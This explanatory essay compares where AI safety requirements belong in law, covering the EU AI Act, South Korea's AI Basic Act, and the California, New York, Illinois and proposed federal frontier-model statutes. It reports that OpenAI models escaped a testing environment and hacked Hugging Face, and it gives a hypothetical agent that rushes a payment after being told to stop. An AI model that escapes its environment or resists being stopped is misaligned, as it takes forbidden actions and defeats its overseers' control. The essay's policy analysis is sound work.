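# Where AI safety requirements belong in law: general AI legislation or dedicated safety statutes

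## The question, the terms and the laws at issue

AI safety requirements are legal duties on companies that build or use artificial intelligence, meant to keep AI systems dependable, under human control and working toward the goals people intend. The European Union put these duties in one broad statute, the AI Act of 2024, while California, New York and Illinois have since passed separate statutes that deal only with severe risks from the most capable models. Many older laws, such as those on defective products or deceptive advertising, also bind AI companies, although they were not written for AI. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which of these kinds of law should contain the main safety requirements.

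Suppose a legislator wants to guarantee that people can shut down a powerful AI model. She can put that requirement in a general AI law, alongside rules on hiring software and credit scoring. She can put it in a separate act that binds only the few companies training the largest models. Or she can pass no new law, reasoning that the threat of lawsuits over losing control of a product already gives companies good reason to keep an off switch.

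In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a dedicated safety bill that would have required developers of the most capable AI models to be able to shut them down. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this "kill switch" as one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains the requirement. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would instead give the government a power to intervene. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final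 order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

A "guarantee of shutdown" might mean that the company keeps a working switch, or that an official can order the company to use it. Neither ensures that the model would not resist being switched off. A system that had copied itself to another machine, or that hid what it was doing, could defeat both the switch and the order. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it does not resist shutdown or correction, and this debate borrows the term from them.

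### Robustness, corrigibility and value alignment

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended despite errors, unusual inputs or attacks. A car's camera that recognizes a stop sign under snow is robust to an unusual input. If it also recognizes a stop sign that someone has covered with stickers chosen to fool the camera, it's robust to that attack too.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to let people correct, retrain or shut it down without resisting. Imagine a software agent booking a holiday. Halfway through, its owner changes her mind and tells it to stop. A corrigible agent stops. An agent that hurries the payment through first, because its task was to book a holiday and stopping would mean failing at the task, is not corrigible. (No malice or consciousness need come into it.)

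Value alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and the goals its developers, its users or society want it to pursue. These groups can want different things. A video site's recommendation program that maximizes minutes watched may suit the site's owner but not a viewer who wanted to stop watching earlier. A statute that required value alignment would therefore have to specify whose goals the system must match.

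A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A robust system with a bad objective pursues that objective dependably. A corrigible system accepts correction from whoever controls it, so corrigibility offers little protection if the system is stolen. Much of the case for corrigibility is that developers who can't be sure they have got a system's aims right will want to be able to change those aims later.

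All three terms came into AI policy from technical research, and policy has adopted "robustness" most readily. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, as quoted by CSIS, recommends investment in "AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs." Statutes seldom use "corrigibility" or "value alignment." Neither term appears in California's SB 53, the 2025 successor to SB 1047, as copied in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). That copy uses "robust" once, in a remark about the evidence available to policymakers. Its closest reference to corrigibility is a mention of a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

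### The legal options

A general AI law, which lawyers also call horizontal legislation, is one statute that governs AI across many uses and risks. The EU AI Act is the leading example. A dedicated safety statute, such as SB 53, is a separate law aimed only at severe risks from the most capable AI models, which American statutes call frontier models. Existing law means law that was not written for AI but still applies to it, including liability, consumer protection, cybersecurity and the rules of particular sectors such as banking.

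The choice reflects a disagreement about how new recent AI is. Older, task-specific AI does one job, such as scoring loan applications, and its developers can test it against known right answers. A single general-purpose model can draft a contract, debug a program and make up a children's story. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people treat general-purpose AI as a fundamentally new class of technology and want new laws and institutions for it, while others would rather adapt existing laws.

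These options don't exclude one another. The AGORA copy of SB 53 shows that its duties add to whatever other law requires, so a developer in California is subject to both the dedicated statute and ordinary liability law. The categories also overlap. The EU AI Act is a general law, but its extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models look much like a dedicated statute. The FRONTIER Act is a dedicated bill, but *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents it as part of a broader package, the Great American AI Act framework. Every country with an AI statute also has courts and a consumer code, so the dispute is about where the main requirement should sit.

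### Technical terms in the statutes

A model is the trained core of an AI product. It consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that help determine how inputs become outputs. A system is the model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, filters, stored instructions and connections to other software. If a bank's website has a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the developer, the company that trains the model, and the bank is the deployer, the business that puts it to use with customers. If the bank turns its chatbot off, that system stops, but the model keeps running for everyone else. A shutdown clause therefore has to specify what must stop and who must be able to stop it.

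According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, SB 53 stood out when Newsom signed it because its requirements apply to developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and not to the businesses that use their tools.

Statutes don't always use terms as engineers do. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as "an engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy," which doesn't distinguish models from systems. It defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. Under that definition, OpenAI deploys a model by releasing it, and the bank in the example is not a "deployer."

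A poor definition can apply a rule to the wrong technology. Wang and colleagues cite A6453-B, an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It defined AI as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, but its provisions on the theft of model weights plainly concerned generative models, which produce text and images. They find the reverse mistake in a New Mexico bill, HB 60, which required disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can disclose those factors for a loan-scoring program, but it's hard to see what a chatbot's developer would disclose.

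The statutes mostly identify the most capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, one elementary calculation such as a multiplication. The total number of operations is a rough measure of the resources that went into a model and a less reliable measure of what it can do. A compute threshold is a legal line set at a particular total. The frontier statutes in California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Engineers also write FLOPS for operations per second, a measure of a machine's speed, and CSIS explains the statutory figure that way, but the statutes count total operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach 10^26.

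### State or federal, strict or light

Arguments about what kind of law to write are often about which government should write it. The Trump administration objects to a patchwork of state rules and wants a single national framework. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, notes that New York's statute is in tension with that aim, partly because its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's. Someone could fully agree with the administration's objection and still favor a dedicated safety statute, provided Congress wrote it.

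The FRONTIER Act would be such a statute. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. Her office says the intended targets are the California, New York and Illinois acts, and that generally applicable state laws would remain in force. Lawyers call it preemption when federal law displaces state law. California's SB 53 similarly overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

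A general AI law can be stricter than one dedicated safety statute and milder than another. An analysis for the California State Assembly called an earlier draft of SB 53 "light-touch". The draft required the largest developers to publish safety plans but prescribed no particular standards for the plans. SB 1047 was also a dedicated bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. CSIS judges that it went much further than the EU AI Act in regulating general-purpose models, since it would have placed duties on the operators of computing clusters and on auditors as well as on developers. The EU Act covers more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law.

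If SB 1047 would have burdened developers too heavily, that is a reason to write a lighter safety statute, such as SB 53, rather than a general AI law. Similarly, complaints that the EU AI Act is too burdensome favor a dedicated safety statute only if the burden comes from the Act's breadth and a narrower law would remove it.

### The laws and their dates

These are the main instruments in the debate, in order of the events that matter most for each.

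- June 2024: the EU enacts the AI Act, a general AI law whose duties apply in stages.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a dedicated safety bill, which therefore never takes effect.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a dedicated statute in effect since January 1, 2026.
- December 19, 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, a dedicated statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027.
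- January 22, 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act, a general AI law that the National Assembly passed in December 2024, takes effect.
- July 6, 2026: Governor J.B. Pritzker signs Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, a dedicated statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- July 23, 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act, a dedicated federal bill with no legal force unless Congress passes it.

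Published summaries disagree about some of the effective dates. SB 53 has no effective-date clause. Under California's constitution, an ordinary statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day wait, which for a bill signed in late September 2025 means January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the same date. CSIS says the act applies from January 2027, but it may have confused the effective date with the deadline for the first reports the act requires from state agencies, some of which are due then.

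As first passed, New York's act was to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the act to change this date to January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The state's official code now includes the 2027 date.

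The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect at the start of 2027, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. But the engrossed bill, the version printed with the amendments made in the legislature, postpones the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor until January 1, 2028. On that timetable, no developer will owe an audit, the act's best-known requirement, during the act's first year.

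In early September 2026, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed that the House had referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. The record listed no later action.

### Where the views part

A legislator drafting a shutdown clause has to word it so that a court can apply it, and "corrigible" has no settled legal meaning. She also has to decide which developers, models and uses the clause binds. Those decisions largely determine whether it covers the events she fears most, a catastrophe or a model that has escaped its developer's control. Even a clause that covers the right events does little unless an agency has the staff and powers to enforce it. People who favor different kinds of law disagree on each of these points. They also disagree about whether such a clause is more likely to pass in a package of AI rules or as its own bill, and about which kind of law will last.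 New York repealed and replaced the text of its RAISE Act little more than three months after the governor first signed it.

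## The case for a general AI law

The EU AI Act has two main parts. The first regulates AI systems according to their use, and the second regulates the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. Negotiators added the second part in 2023, when the rest of the text was well advanced. Supporters of general AI legislation think both kinds of rule belong in one statute, and most of their arguments depend on how the two parts fit together.

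### Rules for uses

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases. Legislators added the ninth ban in 2026, and it takes effect in December. It covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented.

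High-risk systems come next, and companies may sell them if the systems meet certain requirements. This group includes software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, as well as the AI safety components of surgical robots and transport networks. The European Commission summarizes the requirements as data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness. The last two, in Articles 14 and 15, are the closest the Act comes to requiring correctable and dependable AI in everyday products.

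The third level imposes transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most AI systems, such as spam filters, are in the lowest level, which adds no new duties.

### Rules for models

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. The proposal regulated AI according to its use, so it had no obvious place for a model without a particular use. CSIS recounts that the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to modify the text for generative AI. *AI Act* (2023), an August note from the law firm CMS, lists requirements for "foundation models" among the draft's new features. The final Act calls these models general-purpose AI models.

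Every company that provides such a model has four main duties under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 53* reproduces. It must:

- keep technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) or a national authority on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations;
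- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission explains that term as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American statutes, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. For these models the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out four more duties:

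- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

An engineer who reads "assess and mitigate" learns very little about which tests to run, or what result should stop a release.

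### How the Code of Practice fills in the duties

EU law usually leaves such details to harmonised standards, technical norms that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. No such standard exists yet for these models, so the Act lets companies rely on a code of practice until one does. Independent experts spent nine months drafting the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show by other adequate means that they meet them.

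*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks the duty to assess and mitigate into steps. A company first writes a safety framework that sets out risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires, and the company's estimate of when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so.

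Before release, the company also runs a full assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one using model evaluations and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as a set amount of training computation, and reviews the framework at least once a year.

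The Code limits a company's freedom to choose which risks to consider. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch AI policy organization ALLAI, explains that companies must look for risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and the well-being of society. Whatever they find, they must pay particular attention to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation.

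A code is easier to revise than a statute, which matters when testing methods change every few months. But a signatory still writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office can in principle tell a signatory that its criteria are too lax.

### From a model to a hiring tool

Suppose a company in Lyon trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. The model is too small to be covered by California's SB 53, but under the EU Act the company must notify the Commission and carry out all eight duties above.

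A software firm in Dublin then uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The Lyon company remains the provider of the model, and the Dublin firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* confirms that the two can be different companies, with obligations at each level. In the European Commission's published examples, a CV-ranking tool counts as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. Programs that only schedule interviews, or that help candidates tailor their own CVs, are not high-risk.

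The Dublin firm has to document the tool, test it and design it so that a person can oversee it. It can't do all this without help from the model's developer in Lyon, so the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the two to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the developer will supply. If the Dublin firm fine-tunes the model on old job applications, it will take on the developer's duties as well only in exceptional cases, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

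An employer that buys the tool is a deployer, and the Act covers deployers too (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the employer resells the tool under its own brand, it becomes a provider. An employer can also become a provider by setting up an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants, because this changes the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one. The chatbot's original provider must then hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing.

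The original provider owes none of that help, however, if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service could therefore leave a small employer with a provider's obligations and no help from the company that knows the system best.

The model duties have applied since August 2025, but legislators have postponed the high-risk duties for tools like this one until December 2027.

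### What supporters see in a single law

The hiring tool shows why supporters want a law that covers the whole chain. The Dublin firm might choose biased training examples, which would make the rankings unfair even if the model had no flaw. Or the model's weights might contain a flaw that the firm can't fix. A law that binds only developers wouldn't address the first problem, and one that binds only users of AI wouldn't address the second. The EU Act gives both companies duties and requires them to share information.

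Real chains are often more complicated than this one. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds them "far more complex and dynamic" than the roles the Act lays down. A start-up might combine two companies' models with a third company's search tool, switch one of the models every few months, and need new terms each time. This complicates the Act's approach, as it would any law that tried to cover more than one link in the chain.

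Supporters of a general law also care about harms well short of catastrophe. The Commission's case for the Act begins with people who can't find out why a system turned them down for a job or a public benefit. The American frontier statutes concern events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. A biased ranking tool could reject thousands of disabled applicants without coming near either figure. This is a good argument against passing only a dedicated safety statute, but a weaker one for putting everything in one act, because a legislature could protect job applicants in a separate law.

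A general AI law can provide one set of definitions without providing a single supervisor. Under the EU's AI Act, the Lyon and Dublin companies work from the same definitions of "provider" and "high-risk," which spares them the sort of confusion that SB 53 creates with its unusual meaning of "deploy." But the AI Office shares supervision with national authorities, and other EU laws also apply. For example, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an analysis by Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, who finds that neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act can replace the other. The Digital Services Act doesn't regulate how companies train models, but she treats it as the main framework for ChatGPT's effects on elections and minors.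 She wants the teams enforcing the two laws to connect their risk assessments, which suggests that they have not yet done so.

The argument for a general law that bears most directly on advanced AI is that a regulator with legal powers already exists when a new danger appears, so it doesn't have to wait for a parliament. The Commission can change what developers must document without a new act. It can also update the compute threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urge it to do so in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold of 10^25 operations within a few years.

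In October 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that the EU's rules are quite sufficient to deal with rogue AI agents, according to Foo in *La responsable européenne des technologies estime que l'Union est « bien armée »*, a French version of a Reuters interview. She argued that the AI Act covers a model's whole life cycle. She also rejected some companies' complaints that it is already out of date, saying its drafters had foreseen the need for risk assessment, outside experts and continued monitoring.

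The summer's best-known incident is a hard test of that claim. In July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times found that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The Act's text offers support for both readings. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and Samwald and colleagues apply the duty to work done both before and after release. A developer preparing a European launch would have trouble arguing that its pre-release tests were outside the AI Office's authority, though one that kept a model in-house would have a much stronger argument.

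A regulator with the power to act may also be unable to use it well. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen acknowledged the models have become so advanced that they are increasingly hard to assess. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like.

### South Korea's version

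South Korea's AI Basic Act shows that a general law can set separate requirements for powerful models. *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, published by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, governance duties for high-impact AI in sensitive fields, and safety requirements for frontier models. The details are in an enforcement decree, a government regulation that took effect with the act in January, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act and decree combine regulation with support for the AI industry.

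The safety track applies to "high-performance" AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the training threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as the American figure. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* adds that the system must also use cutting-edge technology and pose a risk that could significantly affect users' safety and fundamental rights. An operator could meet the compute threshold and still argue that the track doesn't apply to its system.

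Operators inside it must manage risk throughout the system's life cycle and report to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the ministry's draft safety notice, which divides the work into identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, managing incidents, and reporting by set deadlines. The draft notice is broadly similar to the EU's Code, except that the ministry wrote it. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact, and so be subject to two sets of duties.

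The minister can inspect companies and order them to suspend or correct what they are doing. Foreign operators with no office in Korea must appoint a local agent whom the ministry can contact. Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* that officials described the safety duties as a world first. That is true only among countries, because the EU's duties had applied since the previous August and California's since New Year's Day.

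Critics have attacked the law as both too broad and too weak. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation, argues that the law's definitions cover ordinary tools and that it requires paperwork where it should measure performance. Korean civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent," according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025), partly because so few systems would have safety duties and partly because the government had delayed penalties. Both complaints can be right, since a law can define AI broadly and require little of most systems. The act has been in force for less than nine months and its penalties are on hold, so it is so far better evidence of how to draft a general law than of how well one works.

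### The product-safety objection

European product law works well for elevators. The manufacturer says what the elevator is for, engineers check it against standards for that purpose, and it goes on sale. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow the same pattern, with intended purposes, harmonised standards and conformity assessments. Critics object that a general-purpose model doesn't fit this pattern. The Lyon company's model has no single purpose, and people will keep finding new uses for it after its release. Engineers also know how to test an elevator cable, but there is no agreed test for whether a model would evade its developer's control. Samwald and colleagues concede that finding the most effective safety methods "remains an evolving challenge." Critics can also point to the Act's history, since its original scheme needed a new chapter before it became law.

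Defenders can reply that the new chapter fixed the problem. A developer's extra duties depend on what its model can do, regardless of its intended use, and the Code requires assessment throughout the model's life instead of only once before sale. The Act now has separate rules for finished products and models, roughly matching the distinction Wang and colleagues draw between task-specific and general-purpose AI.

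This reply is largely convincing for models on the market. But the chapter kept product law's focus on the moment when something goes on the market, which suits AI badly. Unlike an elevator that is still a drawing, an AI model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's did when it broke into another company's computers during testing. A dedicated statute could avoid this problem by attaching its duties to training or internal use, but so could an amendment to the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model. The objection is therefore more to how the EU drafted its general law than to having one.

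### Does breadth dilute attention?

The other common objection is that regulators enforcing a law that covers everything from exam scoring to bioweapons will have too little time for bioweapons. There's some evidence for this in Brussels. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its AI safety unit, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarizes. The leaders of the Code's safety drafting had endorsed a target of 100. They also reported that the office's staff were so constantly occupied with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. Copyright also takes up the office's time. Virkkunen says the Commission sent safety questions to about 10 companies and copyright questions to about 20.

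Supporters answer that the Act treats the most serious risks separately, with their own article, their own chapter of the Code and their own unit in the AI Office. A company can't satisfy the Code by writing about discrimination and ignoring loss of control. They can add that a narrow law doesn't guarantee a well-staffed regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute, which the drafters cite as the model for recruiting technical talent, has no regulation to enforce. It succeeded in recruiting by approaching leading experts directly, hiring them quickly and paying far more than government usually does.

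For the objection to hold, critics would have to show that the EU would have hired more safety specialists under a narrower law. The drafters complain about money, pay scales and slow recruitment, and a dedicated statute run by the same Commission would have had the same problems. The point about deadlines is harder to dismiss, because an office responsible for copyright, documentation and safety will sometimes work on whichever is due first.

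## The case for a dedicated safety statute

A legislature can leave copyright out of a safety act so that officials don't have to divide their time between copyright deadlines and bioweapons risks. California's lawmakers have twice passed a bill of this kind. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Its successor, SB 53, requires them to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Much of the debate about dedicated safety statutes is over whether this lighter duty is a sensible first step or too little.

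### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Both houses passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), addresses "critical harm," which includes mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covers harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, does something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

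Before training a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether staff were following it. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything much beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

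To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its protocol with those of companies with comparably powerful models. This would have given a judge with no training in machine learning a basis for the decision. But the test is weak if the whole industry is careless, because a careless developer would look normal.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone, but he objected to the bill's method. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the system worked in a high-risk setting or handled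 sensitive data, and that it lacked an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's co-sponsors, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement that the California State Senate published.

Smaller models may well become dangerous, but that objection applies to any law that relies on a compute threshold, including SB 53, which Newsom signed a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 figure, and the legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law. SB 1047 at least required a state agency to revise the figure every year, whereas under SB 53 only the legislature can change it.

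Newsom's complaint about context is an argument for something like the EU's list of high-risk uses. That approach suits hiring software but not the risk of weapons development, because a model that can explain how to make a nerve agent is as dangerous in a homework helper as in a chemistry lab.

His demand for evidence had the most effect on what came next.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers and policy experts. Their June 2025 report favored transparency, whistleblower protection and the use of outside evaluators. Tran (2025) recounts in *Governing Frontier AI* that the report called for "targeted interventions" and that Senator Wiener revised SB 53 to match it more closely.

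SB 53 kept the written safety plan, the duty to publish it, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what Wiener gave up: every duty that applied before training, the annual audits, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, penalties tied to the cost of computation, and the shutdown requirement, which critics had called technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 also dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the duties on operators of computing clusters, and a proposed nine-member Board of Frontier Models.

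The bill continued to shrink in the legislature. CSIS notes that a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added in July 2025 but removed before the final version. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million and an exemption for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 was the first American frontier AI bill to count a model's escape from its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe.

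### What a developer has to do

Suppose a San Francisco company with $2 billion in annual revenue is about to train a model above the threshold. Under the text in AGORA, it has five main duties.

The company must first have and publish a frontier AI framework, the act's name for a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also address risks from the company's own use of the model, including the risk that the model will get around oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

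When the company releases the model, it publishes a transparency report. The report includes basic information, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. More usefully, it summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, including their results and how much outsiders were involved. The company can put all of this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model.

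The third duty covers models the company uses internally, whether or not it releases them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential. The EU Act has no equally explicit duty, and its text is unclear about models not yet on the market.

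The company must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The theft of a model's weights counts as an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result, so the company would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if nobody had yet been harmed. SB 1047 would have required a report of any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The Assembly's analysis shows that legislators deliberately narrowed some of the categories to incidents that result in harm. One category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases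 catastrophic risk.

Finally, the company can't punish or silence employees who warn the authorities or a manager that it has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. It must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and proves that her warning contributed to her dismissal, the company has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. An engineer on another team who found a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers.

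A start-up that trained an equally large model but earned less than $500 million would only have to publish the basic part of the transparency report, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. It would not need a framework or summaries of internal use.

### How New York and Illinois differ

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act, as amended, "directly copies the text of the California law" in many places. The differences that matter most to a developer are that New York allows 72 hours to report an incident, where California usually allows 15 days, and that New York's final text drops the first version's whistleblower protections. CSIS considers their removal a missed opportunity, because they impose little burden and can bring early warnings.

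Illinois SB 315 follows California on incident deadlines but requires outside audits. Auditors must write a report that identifies any noncompliance, and they can face penalties themselves. CSIS worries that this could deter the independent researchers who now do much of this work.

### What supporters see in a narrow act

Supporters point out that these laws burden very few companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight fall under SB 53. CSIS, using public estimates of training computation in May 2026, counts only two, OpenAI and xAI. Brookings also writes that no current model passes the compute threshold, while CSIS counts three that do. By either estimate, a business that only uses AI to sort invoices has nothing to file.

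The burden on those few is also small, since SB 53 mostly requires what leading developers already claimed to do. Supporters say the law still adds something because it binds the companies that lag behind. Tran gives the example of xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing after its chatbot produced antisemitic posts. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's act, compares it to the state's cybersecurity rules for banks. He writes in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that those rules formalized what responsible companies already did, and that Wall Street did not move to Delaware.

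Some opponents think that developers are the wrong target. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* argues that New York's act neglects the rest of the value chain, and City Journal's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) disputes the assumption that models are the key point for ensuring safety. This objection would be strong if the harm were biased hiring, but it is weaker for the risks in these statutes, because a bank that rents a model can't remove the model's knowledge of pathogens or stop a thief from copying its weights.

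A dedicated safety statute also makes it harder to trade safety duties for unrelated provisions. In a bill with many subjects, legislators can give up a safety duty to win something on copyright or facial recognition. Legislators had much less to trade with in SB 53, whose only other subject was a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Most of the bargaining was over safety duties and industry's objections to them, and legislators still gave up a good deal on safety. A narrow bill doesn't stop them from weakening safety duties in response to such objections.

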